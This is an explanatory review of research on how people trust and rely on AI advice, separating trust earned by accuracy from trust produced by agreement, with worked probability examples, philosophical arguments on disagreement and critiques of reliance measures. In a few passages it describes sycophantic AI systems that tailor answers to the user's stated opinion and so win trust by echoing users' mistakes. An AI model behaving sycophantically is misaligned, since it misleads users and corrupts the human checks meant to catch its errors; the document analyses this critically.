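# Telling Warranted Trust from Agreement in Studies of Reliance on AI Advice

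## Trust, reliance and agreement in experiments with AI advice

People now make many decisions with a recommendation from an AI system, such as a suggested diagnosis or a suggested verdict on a disputed claim. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study how far people trust such advice, how far it changes their answers, and whether they trust the systems that deserve it. Much of the method comes from older experiments on advice between people. The results matter for AI oversight, which often ends with a person approving or rejecting what a system proposes, because approval does little good if it doesn't depend on the quality of the proposal.

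Throughout this research, it is difficult to tell whether people prefer an adviser because it is accurate or because it agrees with them. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) compared two advisers that were each right on about 71% of cases. One gave the same answer as the participant on 77% of cases, the other on 52%. Participants picked the one that agreed more often 61% of the time. Accuracy cannot explain this preference, since both advisers were equally accurate.

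Two equally accurate advisers can differ this much because they make mistakes on different cases. The agreeing adviser made most of its mistakes on cases the participant also got wrong, and because the task had only two options, both gave the same wrong answer. The other adviser made most of its mistakes on cases the participant got right. Shared errors are mistakes that a person and an adviser make on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

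Few experiments on AI advice match their systems this carefully. When an experiment compares a more accurate system with a less accurate one, the first usually also agrees with users more often. If users trust it more, they may have noticed that it is more accurate, or only that it agrees with them.

### One trial of the judge-adviser task

Most of the experiments use the judge-adviser task, in which a person (the judge) answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then keeps or revises their own. Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt (2025), in *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System*, credit the design to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). They list three very robust findings from research using this task: people give more weight to better advice, they give too much weight to their own opinion relative to the advice, and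 they become more accurate when they take independent, well-meant advice.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, used a version with a simple visual question. Two boxes of about 200 dots each appear on a screen for 160 milliseconds, and the participant says which box held more. Software adjusts the difference in the number of dots until the participant, working alone, is right about 70% of the time.

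In an example trial, the right-hand box holds more dots, but the participant thinks the left one does. The participant marks this answer on a scale from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right", which has no midpoint, so everyone must choose a side. A face then appears, and a recorded voice says the answer was on the right. With the first mark still visible, the participant switches to the right-hand side of the scale. In one group, a tone follows any wrong final answer, so silence here means the answer was right. In the other group, the next trial begins without feedback. After every second block of trials, participants rate each adviser from 1 to 50 on questions such as how accurate and how trustworthy it was. A few trials in each block have no adviser, which discourages people from clicking anything at first and waiting for help.

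| Term | Meaning | On this trial |
|---|---|---|
| Initial judgment | The person's answer before seeing the advice | Left |
| Accuracy | The share of cases in which the advice is correct | One more correct case |
| Agreement rate | The share of cases in which the advice matches the initial judgment | One more mismatch |
| Final agreement | The share of cases in which the final answer matches the advice | One more match |
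| Switch rate | Among initial disagreements, the share in which the person adopts the advice | One more switch |
| Reliance | The effect of the advice on the final answer | The answer moved from left to right |
| Trust | The person's belief that the adviser is reliable | Unknown until the next rating |
| Feedback | Information about the correct answer after the decision | The silence, for the group that can hear tones |

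The same steps work with an AI adviser. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide from ten symptoms whether an invented patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The participants gave a first diagnosis, saw the AI's, and decided again. Most researchers in this area use this order. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice, 20 of which had more than one decision step.

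Researchers need the participant's initial judgment to detect reliance. If the participant had answered "right" from the start, the final answer would still have matched the advice and counted towards final agreement, even though the advice might have had no effect. Von Felten and colleagues therefore exclude cases where the first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or merely held the same opinion. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker follows the AI's recommendation. Anyone who uses that definition still has to decide how to treat people who would have given the same answer without the advice.

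Trust and reliance also need separate names. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a widely used review of how people work with automatic systems, Lee and See class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust "guides, but does not completely determine". An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis point out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. An adviser can therefore get a high trust rating and a low switch rate, or the reverse, without either measurement being faulty.

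Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust exists only where the user sees some risk in depending on the system. If the user already knows the answer, or loses nothing by being wrong, trust ratings measure something else. The dots task meets half of this condition. Participants are wrong on three trials in ten and could use the help, but they lose very little by making a mistake. Results from such tasks are good evidence of how people form a belief about an adviser's reliability, but weaker evidence of how much they would risk on that belief.

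### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

Lee and See judge whether trust is appropriate mainly by its level, and call it calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and leads people to use automation where it fails, while distrust falls short of it and leads them to reject automation that would have helped. They also describe resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between better and worse systems. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability makes only a small difference in trust.

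Jacovi and colleagues classify trust by its cause. They use "contract" to mean whatever the user trusts the system to do, such as predict correctly. A system that can keep the contract is trustworthy. Trust is warranted if this capability causes it, so that a change in the capability would change the trust. Any other trust is unwarranted, even if the system always keeps the contract. Their example of unwarranted trust is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. This user will usually be right to expect good predictions, because a project with a large budget tends to produce both a good interface and a good model. But if the engineers damaged the model and left the interface alone, the user would go on trusting it.

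Some writers use "calibrated" and "warranted" to mean the same thing. The interface example shows why this is a mistake, and an example about agreement shows it with numbers. A participant is right on 70 of 100 cases and gets no feedback. An adviser is also right on 70, and happens to match the participant's initial judgment on 70. The participant counts the matches and concludes that the adviser is right about 70% of the time. This belief is calibrated. Then somebody replaces the adviser with one that is right on only 50 cases, no better than a coin toss, but still matches the participant on 70.

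| | First adviser | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees where the participant is right (70 cases) | 55 | 45 |
| Agrees where the participant is wrong (30 cases) | 15 | 25 |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 70% |
| Correct by agreeing, plus correct by disagreeing | 55 + 15 | 45 + 5 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |

The participant sees 70 matches both times and has no reason to change the estimate. That level of trust is right before the swap but 20 points too high after it.

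Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to test whether trust is warranted. The experimenter measures trust, changes how good the model really is (for example, by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measures trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

This procedure is too lenient when participants get no feedback on the advice. A better model normally agrees with a competent user more often, so even a participant who only counts matches between the model's answers and their own will report more trust after the model improves. That trust technically meets the definition of warranted trust, because accuracy produced the matches and the matches produced the trust. But it stays warranted only while matches track accuracy. They can stop tracking it when the user and the model make the same errors, or when the model is sycophantic,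 meaning that it tends to fit its answers to the opinion the user has shown.

A stricter test varies the adviser's accuracy, holds the agreement rate fixed, and checks whether trust changes. If it does not, participants were responding to agreement or to something else that stayed the same. Pescetelli and Yeung made this comparison in their second experiment, with advisers who were right on about 60% or 80% of trials. With feedback, trust ratings changed with accuracy. Without feedback, they changed with the agreement rate but did not detectably change with accuracy, although accuracy still had a small effect on how far the advice moved people's answers. With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a weak effect of accuracy on the ratings.

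### Accepting an answer and trusting an adviser

"People trust those who agree with them" can describe two different effects. In one, a person who has just answered "left" hears an adviser say "left" and may accept the advice immediately, without much thought about whether it is sound. This can happen even with an adviser the person has never dealt with before. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce people's scrutiny of its reasoning.

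Reputation takes longer to form, as matches over many trials lead the person to regard the adviser as reliable. This trust is easiest to detect at the next disagreement, because a person who has it will give way more readily to advice that contradicts them. A reputation built on matches can therefore lead people to abandon correct answers, while easy acceptance of matching advice leaves them stuck with mistakes they had already made.

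People also do not always prefer an adviser that recommends the option their values favour. Park and colleagues gave 121 people eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers replied to each. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, for reasons drawn from those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third argued from the participant's own values for the opposite option. When asked whom they would consult, participants chose the third adviser 40% of the time, ahead of each of the others by 8 to 10 percentage points. When they imagined giving the advisers new tasks, this preference weakened and shifted towards the first adviser, which matched both their values and the option those values favoured.

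The study cannot measure accuracy because the dilemmas have no correct answer. The researchers also inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire about values rather than using the participant's own initial judgment. The study is still a useful warning against inferring a preference for an adviser directly from agreement with its recommendations.

### Why trust and agreement rise together

A correlation between trust and agreement in an experiment could have at least three causal explanations, and all of them can be true of the same data.

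Greater accuracy can raise both agreement and trust. In the dots task, an adviser whose mistakes are independent of the participant's will agree with the participant on 54% of trials if it is right 60% of the time, and on 62% if it is right 80% of the time. Trust can rise because people respond to signs of quality. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which participants relied more on systems that experimenters had described as more accurate, or that participants had seen to be more accurate. These two manipulations differ because a stated accuracy figure can raise trust before the system has given any advice. People who use a system without feedback get much of their information about its accuracy from whether its advice matches their own judgments.

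Agreement can also raise trust without any difference in accuracy, as it did with the two advisers at 71%. Raees and Papangelis describe the everyday case, in which someone places high trust in a system that aligns with them and never properly assesses its advice.

Trust can also increase final agreement, because people who already trust a system adopt more of its answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people look at claims alongside an AI's verdict and choose between using that verdict and doing more research. Participants who reported more trust in the system tended to make more use of its explanations, and those who reported less tended to rely more on the documents behind its verdict. This association does not show whether trust led people to lean on the AI. Participants saw the AI's verdict together with the claim, without first committing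 to a verdict of their own. Some may have found that the AI matched their own view of the claim, and for that reason both made do with its explanation and rated it as trustworthy.

An initial judgment helps here because, on any single trial, trust in the adviser can change the final answer but not the answer the person gave before the advice arrived. The agreement rate is therefore a safer measure than final agreement, though not over a long session. Schultze and colleagues found in three experiments that advice improved people's initial estimates on later questions of the same kind, particularly when the advice was good. If people learn most from advisers they trust, they will start to answer as those advisers would, and trust will then raise the agreement rate too. Von Felten and colleagues added the trial number to their analysis because they noticed that repeated exposure to the AI could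 shift the diagnoses people gave before seeing its advice.

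## When agreement is evidence of accuracy

People who get no feedback can still learn how accurate an adviser is by comparing the advice with their own initial judgments, because an adviser who keeps disagreeing with a competent person is probably making mistakes. How much they can learn this way depends on how accurate they are and whether they and the adviser make mistakes independently.

### The agreement rate of two independent judges

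Call the person's accuracy *a* and the adviser's accuracy *b*. In a two-choice task there is only one wrong answer, so the two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both are right with probability *ab* and both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*):

agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

With *a* = 0.7, as in the dots task, this gives the two agreement rates mentioned earlier: 0.56 + 0.06 = 62% for an 80% adviser and 0.42 + 0.12 = 54% for a 60% adviser. The better adviser agrees more often, so a participant who trusts whichever adviser agrees more will pick the better one. But as Pescetelli and Yeung point out, a participant who uses the agreement rate to estimate accuracy will underrate good advisers, unless the participant never makes mistakes. Here the estimates are 18 and 6 points too low, and a 20-point difference in accuracy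 looks like an 8-point one. Even an adviser who is always right would agree on only 70% of trials, and would seem no better than the participant.

The formula can also be written as (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*b*. The agreement rate rises by 2*a* − 1 points for each point of extra accuracy in the adviser, and this slope depends only on the person's accuracy.

| Person's accuracy | Slope | Agreement with a 60% adviser | Agreement with an 80% adviser |
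|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 59% | 77% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 54% | 62% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | −0.2 | 48% | 44% |

Someone who is guessing agrees with every adviser half the time, so they learn nothing about any adviser from agreement. Someone who does worse than chance, as people can on trick questions, agrees more often with less accurate advisers and so ranks advisers in the wrong order. When someone does only slightly better than chance, agreement rises only slightly with an adviser's accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung saw the effect of this in a simulation where agents sorted stimuli into two categories, got no feedback, and learned from agreement whom to trust. On average, the agents put more trust in those with more accurate perception, but agents with poor perception varied less in how much they trusted others.

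People who know their own accuracy can correct the estimate. With *a* = 0.7, they subtract 0.30 from the agreement rate and divide by 0.4, which turns 62% back into 80%. The division also multiplies any chance variation in the agreement rate by 2.5. Without feedback, a participant would need about 300 trials with each adviser for the gap between 60% and 80% accuracy to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a difference from noise. With feedback, they would need about 40. Participants in Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment met each adviser 100 times.

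### What a single answer reveals

Suppose an adviser is either good, with 80% accuracy, or no better than a coin toss, and the person thinks these equally likely. The person answers "left" with 70% confidence, and the adviser also says "left". A good adviser would agree with probability 0.62, and one that guesses at random would agree with probability 0.50. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the adviser is good rises from 0.50 to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.50), or 0.55. If the adviser had said "right", it would have fallen to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.50), or 0.43.

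| How sure the person is | Adviser is good, after agreement | Adviser is good, after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 95% | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.62 | 0.29 |

The last row shows how much a person would learn from feedback, because someone who is certain of the answer, and right to be, knows whether the adviser was correct. At 95%, the person learns nearly as much from their own judgment. At 70%, each answer changes the estimate only a little, but the changes add up. For example, 62 agreements in 100 trials make the good adviser about 18 times as likely as the coin.

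All of this assumes that the person's confidence is calibrated, so that they are right 95% of the time when they feel 95% sure. If someone feels 95% sure but is right only 70% of the time, their trust in the adviser will drop to 0.32 after a disagreement that justified 0.43. Overconfident people therefore lose too much trust in an adviser who disagrees with them and gain too much in one who agrees.

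The adviser's answer should also change how sure the person is of their own. Before the advice, this adviser's expected accuracy is 65%, halfway between 80% and 50%. If the person was 70% sure of "left", agreement should raise that to 81% and disagreement should lower it to 56%. Disagreement should also lower their trust in the adviser, but only slightly.

### Three rules for learning about an adviser

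Few people carry out Bayesian calculations on every trial. Pescetelli and Yeung compare three simpler rules to see what a person would come to believe from each kind of information.

Under the *accuracy* rule, the person counts how often the adviser turns out to be right, which requires feedback. Under the *consensus* rule, the person counts every agreement as a correct answer from the adviser and every disagreement as a mistake. Under the *confidence* rule, the person also goes by agreement, but allows for their own chance of being wrong. In Pescetelli and Yeung's example, a person is 80% sure of "left" and the adviser disagrees. The adviser's chance of being correct is zero under the consensus rule and 20% under the confidence rule, since the person is wrong on one such occasion in five.

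Confidence is useful here because it varies between trials. Suppose a participant is right on 90% of the trials that seem clear and 50% of those that feel like guesses. With equal numbers of each, their accuracy is the usual 70% overall. On the guesses, every adviser agrees with them half the time. On the clear trials, an 80% adviser agrees 74% of the time and a 60% adviser 58%, a gap of 16 percentage points, which is double the gap across all trials. A participant who learns mainly from the clear trials will therefore tell the advisers apart sooner. They can also discover that an adviser is more accurate than they are, which Pescetelli and Yeung note is impossible for someone who only counts agreements.

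When the adviser's mistakes are independent of the person's, all three rules favour the same advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung therefore needed advisers who shared the person's mistakes in order to find out which rule people follow.

### Shared errors

Shared errors add one term to the formula. Let *c* be the covariance between the person being right and the adviser being right, which is the amount by which the share of cases both get right exceeds *ab*. If neither one's accuracy changes, every additional case that both get right comes with an additional case that both get wrong. The agreement rate therefore rises by twice *c*:

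agreement rate = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) + 2*c*

With *c* = 0.13, an adviser who is 60% accurate agrees with our participant, who is 70% accurate, on 80% of trials. This is far more often than an independent adviser with 80% accuracy would agree, so a participant who counts agreements will prefer the worse adviser. The coin-toss adviser who matched a participant on 70 of 100 cases was similar, with *c* = 0.10.

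Pescetelli and Yeung warn that people who judge advisers by agreement will overestimate those whose opinions correlate with their own. The agreement rate counts the cases that both parties get right and the cases that both get wrong, while the adviser's accuracy counts the cases that both get right and the cases that only the adviser gets right. The agreement rate therefore overestimates accuracy when the adviser shares more than half of the person's mistakes. When the adviser shares less than half, it underestimates accuracy, even if their opinions are somewhat correlated.

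Without the assumption that the person and the adviser err independently, their agreement rate is weak evidence of the adviser's accuracy. If a person with 70% accuracy agrees with an adviser on 62% of cases, the adviser could be right on as few as 32% of cases, if it shares all of the person's mistakes, or as many as 92%, if it shares none. The adviser's accuracy can differ from the agreement rate by up to the person's own error rate in either direction. A person with 95% accuracy could therefore place the adviser's accuracy within five points of the agreement rate, whatever errors they share.

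Shared errors can come from common news sources, a common social group, or the same mental shortcuts. They can also arise because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a person and an adviser are each right on 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and half the cases are hard. Even if their mistakes are independent within each kind of case, they will agree on 66% of all cases, compared with 58% for two independent judges who are each right on 70% of cases. The confidence rule handles this problem well as long as the person notices which cases are hard, because they will then learn little from agreement on those cases.

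Judging advice by agreement gives no protection when the person is sure and wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung imagine a guest at a blind tasting who is certain that a wine is very expensive and dismisses a brilliant sommelier for saying otherwise. The guest would place the most trust in another guest who made the same mistake. A sycophantic AI system gains trust in the same way by repeating the user's mistakes, whatever mistakes it would have made without knowing the user's opinion.

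Researchers who compare the mistakes of people and machines often use a measure called error consistency. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two raters:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

"Expected" means the agreement rate of two independent judges with the same accuracies. The measure is 0 for independent mistakes, positive for shared ones, and negative if the two tend to fail on different cases. For a person with 70% accuracy:

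| Adviser's accuracy | Expected agreement | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 80% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 0.40 |
| 70% | 58% | 66% | 0.19 |
| 80% | 62% | 60% | −0.05 |

A score of 1 is possible only if the person and the adviser are equally accurate. If the person is 70% accurate and the adviser 60%, they must differ on at least a tenth of cases, so their score can be at most 0.78. Users who get no feedback cannot calculate the score because it requires knowing both accuracies, which researchers can work out from an answer key.

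When a task has more than two options, two people can both be wrong and still disagree, which makes agreement better evidence of accuracy. If mistakes among von Felten and colleagues' three possible diagnoses were independent and split evenly between the wrong ones, a person with 70% accuracy would agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 59% of cases and with a 60% accurate adviser on 48%. That gap is 11 points, compared with 8 for two options. But much of this benefit disappears if people who err tend to choose the same wrong answer. Error consistency usually records only whether each answer was right, so these tasks also need a measure of which wrong answers people choose. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) tests whether a language model that gets a multiple-choice question wrong chooses the wrong option students choose most often. The test covers 3,202 questions in six subject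 areas, which students answer correctly 60.5% of the time on average.

People and language models do badly on some of the same problems. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), both filled in missing words in short problems about everyday causes. They did well on a version where the soup gets "warmer", and badly on one where the soup is on the table and gets "colder". Changing a single word could raise or lower the accuracy of both. The researchers also looked for participants whose answers were suspiciously close to a model's, because anyone who secretly used a chatbot would create artificial overlap.

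These results make it unsafe to assume that *c* is zero when a person works with a language model. They do not establish a typical value for *c*, because the researchers chose problems that bring out such failures. The researchers also found that different language models made remarkably similar mistakes, so a user who checks one model's answer against another's should not count the second as an independent opinion.

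### Whether people may judge an adviser by their own opinions

Judging an adviser by answers that the adviser disputes seems suspect, even when the mistakes in those answers are independent of the adviser's. Philosophers disagree about when it is rational.

Bayesian models of source reliability support treating agreement as evidence of accuracy. In the best-known one, from Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), a source either always reports the truth or answers at random, and the listener does not know which. Suppose a listener is 70% sure of a claim, thinks the source equally likely to be either kind, and hears it deny the claim. If random answers are equally often yes and no, the probability that the source is reliable falls from 0.50 to 0.38, even though the listener also moves toward the source's answer, lowering the probability of the claim from 0.70 to 0.44.

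People seem to reason roughly like this. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes how a source's reliability affects belief in a claim and how the claim affects the source's perceived reliability. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch studied how people revise their trust in sources, including sources that share a background, and found support for Bovens and Hartmann's model.

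Revising trust in a source can look rational and still do very little to improve accuracy. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated agents who received ten reports about one claim from one source. After each report, an agent revised both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source. Their final beliefs were about as accurate as those of agents whose trust never changed. Agents who began by trusting a source that consistently lied did not discover that it was lying.

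The agents ran into difficulty because they compared each new report with an opinion that the same source had already influenced. Once a listener believes a source's first report, the source will agree with the listener simply by repeating it. In the dots task, participants make a new initial judgment about a new question on each trial, so they have a separate check on the advice each time. The case for learning from agreement is therefore much stronger there than in a long conversation about one question.

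Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, raises a more basic objection. Two friends who consider themselves equally good at judging horse races watch the same race. One becomes confident that Horse A won, and the other that Horse B did. If the first friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being the one who is right, the disagreement would be some evidence that the first friend is the better judge. After many such races, the first friend could be almost certain of it without ever learning who won. Elga considers this kind of reasoning, which philosophers call bootstrapping, absurd and concludes that each friend should give the two verdicts equal weight.

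Both of the rules that work without feedback can lead to this mistake. Suppose the participant and the adviser are each 70% accurate and make independent mistakes, so that they agree on 58% of trials. A participant using the consensus rule concludes that the adviser is right 58% of the time. A participant who is always 70% sure and averages the chances that the confidence rule assigns (0.7 for an agreement, 0.3 for a disagreement) arrives at 53%, so under both rules the participant judges an equally accurate adviser to be the less accurate of the two.

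This is a fault in how the rules use agreement, and Bayes' rule corrects it. The adviser is right half the time when two equals disagree, as Elga requires, and 84% of the time when they agree, because two independent judges are more likely to agree on a correct answer than on a wrong one. Averaged over all trials, these figures give 70%, the adviser's true accuracy. The confidence rule's 0.7 and 0.3 would be correct only for an adviser whom the participant already expected to be right half the time.

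Bayesian learners still need some independent knowledge of their own accuracy. Suppose each of the two friends is equally likely to be 90% or 50% accurate. After one disagreement, the probability of being 90% accurate falls from 0.50 to 0.40 for both, so there is no reason to think either friend is more accurate than the other. If the first friend instead knew from past results that they were right 70% of the time, only their estimate of the second friend's accuracy would fall. Participants in the dots experiments had some of this knowledge even in the groups without feedback on each trial, because everyone saw their percentage of correct final answers after each block.

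Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* defends a principle called Independence, under which people should assess someone else's opinion on a question "in a way that doesn't rely on the reasoning behind [their] initial belief". This rules out the argument "I am right about this, so anyone who disagrees is unreliable", but still allows people to use facts about how they reached their answer.

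Christensen illustrates the difference with two friends who split a restaurant bill. If one works out in their head that each share is $43 and the other gets $45, each should become much less confident. Now suppose the first friend has done the sum repeatedly on paper and with a calculator, and the second claims to have done the same. Two people who were that careful would almost never reach different answers, so something strange has probably happened. One of them may be joking, drunk or confused. The first friend can rule out most of these explanations for themselves but not for the other, and so may stay confident in $43. Independence allows this because the first friend could have made the same argument before seeing the bill.

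The Bayesian update passes the same test. A participant could work out the whole table of probabilities before the dots appear, because it depends on how sure they will be, not on which side they will choose. On Elga's view, people may also take into account how confident each of them was before they learned of the disagreement. The consensus rule fails the test because it always treats the participant's answer as correct.

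Repeated disagreement can restore the confidence that a single disagreement took away. In Christensen's example, a person owns an almanac that is correct 98% of the time. Of other people's almanacs, 99% are equally accurate, and the remaining 1% are correct only 1% of the time. On yes-or-no questions with independent mistakes, one disagreement with a stranger's almanac should reduce the owner's confidence in the disputed entry from 98% to 60% and raise the chance that the stranger's almanac is a bad one from 1% to 20%. After three disagreements in a row, that chance exceeds 99% and the owner can trust the first entry again, though Christensen's example runs to 17 disagreements. The owner can learn this without assuming that any disputed entry is true, but needs a good reason, such as a reliable publisher, to trust their own almanac in the first place.

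Such independent reasons are harder to find in politics or ethics. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls and when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of it. Elga thinks Ann may conclude from those earlier disagreements that she is more likely than Beth to be right about abortion. He accepts the consequence that people will mostly defer to advisers who share their views on related matters.

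One could object that Ann is assuming she is right about the related questions, and should treat the whole group as one large dispute. Elga replies that once Ann sets aside so much of her outlook, she has no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is. Christensen is not sure, because Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. On Christensen's account, the pressure on Ann to revise her beliefs depends on how strong her independent reasons are for thinking Beth equally reliable. As the dispute spreads, fewer such reasons remain, so the pressure gradually weakens. This also explains why nobody has to give up their beliefs when a stranger in a foil hat rejects nearly all of them.

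Elga allows us to judge people by their views on related questions, but this is risky because like-minded people often share errors on those questions. If Ann and another friend learned their views from the same teachers, they will agree about souls and dying infants whether or not the teachers were right. Christensen discusses an extreme case from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. Two people who regard each other as equals are 70% and 90% confident of a claim, when their evidence supports only 20% confidence. After learning each other's opinions, they settle on 80%. *Disagreement and Easy Bootstrapping* makes the general objection that if such compromises were always rational, people could acquire rational beliefs far too easily. Christensen answers that the two may have responded properly to each other's opinions, but their belief is still irrational because they misread the original evidence.

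Pescetelli and Yeung simulated a population in which groups of agents had different expectations about which of two answers was more common. Without feedback, agents learned whom to trust from agreement, so they came to trust those who shared their bias and distrust the rest, and the population split into clusters. With feedback, the population did not split.

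## How measures of reliance mix trust with agreement

Several common measures of reliance rise when an AI system agrees with people more often, even if nobody changes an answer because of the AI's advice. Researchers can avoid this by leaving out the cases where the person and the AI agree, but the remaining cases are an unusual sample. Applying the measures to the same 100 cases shows both problems.

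Suppose a participant with 70% accuracy works with an AI that has 80% accuracy and makes independent mistakes:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant right at first | 56 | 14 |
| Participant wrong at first | 24 | 6 |

Three hypothetical participants start with the same answers, which match the AI's on 62 cases and differ on 38. The AI is right on 24 of those 38 and wrong on 14. All three participants keep every answer that matches the AI's. The first never changes an answer. The second switches to the AI's answer on a random half of the disagreements, 12 where the AI is right and 7 where it is wrong. The third is more selective, switching on 18 of the 24 where the AI is right and only 3 of the 14 where it is wrong.

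| | Never switches | Switches at random | Switches selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final agreement | 62% | 81% | 83% |
| Final agreement when the AI is wrong | 30% | 65% | 45% |
| Switch rate | 0% | 50% | 55% |
| Relative AI reliance | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Relative self-reliance | 100% | 50% | 79% |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 75% | 85% |

### Trust ratings

A trust rating is usually the average of a few questionnaire items, such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy". It is not in the table because it cannot be calculated from the 100 cases. Researchers can collect one without an initial judgment or an answer key, so it is the easiest measure to add to a study.

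If participants get no feedback, their ratings may reflect the 62 matches more than the AI's accuracy. Ratings also predict behaviour only weakly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so one accounts for about 18% of the variation in the other. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found that rated trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with final agreement, and the same with the switch rate.

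### Final agreement

final agreement = final answers that match the advice / all final answers

This measure needs only the advice and the final answer. Its name varies between papers. Spillner and colleagues call it the "agreement rate" and use "match rate" for how often the AI matches a person's first answer.

As long as nobody abandons an answer that the AI agrees with, final agreement has two parts:

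final agreement = agreement rate + (1 − agreement rate) × switch rate

For the selective participant, final agreement is 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.55, or 83%. The first term, initial agreement, has nothing to do with reliance and is often the larger of the two. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, final agreement was 73% and the average switch rate was 35%. The formula implies that participants' first answers matched the AI on roughly 59% of cases, so about four fifths of the final agreement would have occurred without any advice.

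A second AI is also right on 80 cases but agrees with the participant on 80 instead of 62. The participant and this AI are both right on 65 cases and both wrong on 15. Only the AI is right on 15, and only the participant on 5. The participant who never changes an answer now has a final agreement of 80%, up from 62%, but still does not rely on the AI. A researcher who treated final agreement as reliance would report that people relied much more on the second AI.

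The same problem affects a common measure of over-reliance, final agreement on the cases where the AI is wrong. With the first AI, the participant who never switches is counted as accepting 6 of 20 wrong answers, or 30%. With the second AI, the count is 15 of 20, or 75%. All of these wrong answers are the participant's own mistakes. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed judged reliance in this way, by whether the final answer followed correct advice and departed from incorrect advice.

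Reliance can also change without the change showing in final agreement. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), an early study of AI advice, used both measures. Participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They then saw the AI's prediction and chose whether to submit theirs or the AI's. If the two matched, the software submitted that answer automatically. Participants were right about 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

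One analysis compared nine people who saw only the AI's prediction, nine who also saw how confident the AI was, and nine who saw an explanation instead. The switch rate differed between the groups (p = .028) and was highest among those who saw the AI's confidence. Final agreement did not differ detectably (p = .54). Given these accuracies, people would disagree with the AI on only 43% of cases if their mistakes were independent of the AI's, so a 10-point rise in the switch rate would add only about 4 points to final agreement. Chance differences in how often people matched the AI could easily hide an effect that small. The groups were very small, but people also switched more when they saw the AI's confidence in the main experiment, which had 72 participants.

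### Switch rate and weight of advice

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements

To calculate the switch rate, researchers need participants' initial judgments. Unlike final agreement, the switch rate is 0% for a participant who never switches, whichever AI they work with. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports both measures, and Raees and Papangelis found each in 8 of their 22 studies.

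If the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far a person moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The two-choice task is a special case. If "left" is 0 and "right" is 1, the weight is 1 when a person switches and 0 when they don't, so the average over the 38 disagreements is the switch rate. On the 62 matches, the weight is undefined because the denominator is zero.

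Near-matches between a first numerical estimate and the advice also cause trouble. If the first estimate is 59 and the advice is 60, a final answer of 61 gives a weight of 2 and a final answer of 57 gives −2, though the person has hardly moved. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes two ways to handle this. One is to drop rounds where the gap between estimate and advice is less than 5 units, limit the remaining weights to between 0 and 1, and average them. The other is to fit a single weight to all rounds, which in effect counts each round in proportion to the square of its gap.

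These choices can change the measured weight a great deal. Suppose a person moves 2 units towards advice that was 2 units away, and then 4 units towards advice that was 20 units away. The plain average of the two weights, 1 and 0.2, is 0.6, but the fitted weight is 0.21, and dropping the trial with the small gap leaves 0.2. If people accept nearby advice more readily, an adviser who agrees with them more closely will get a higher plain average without being trusted any more.

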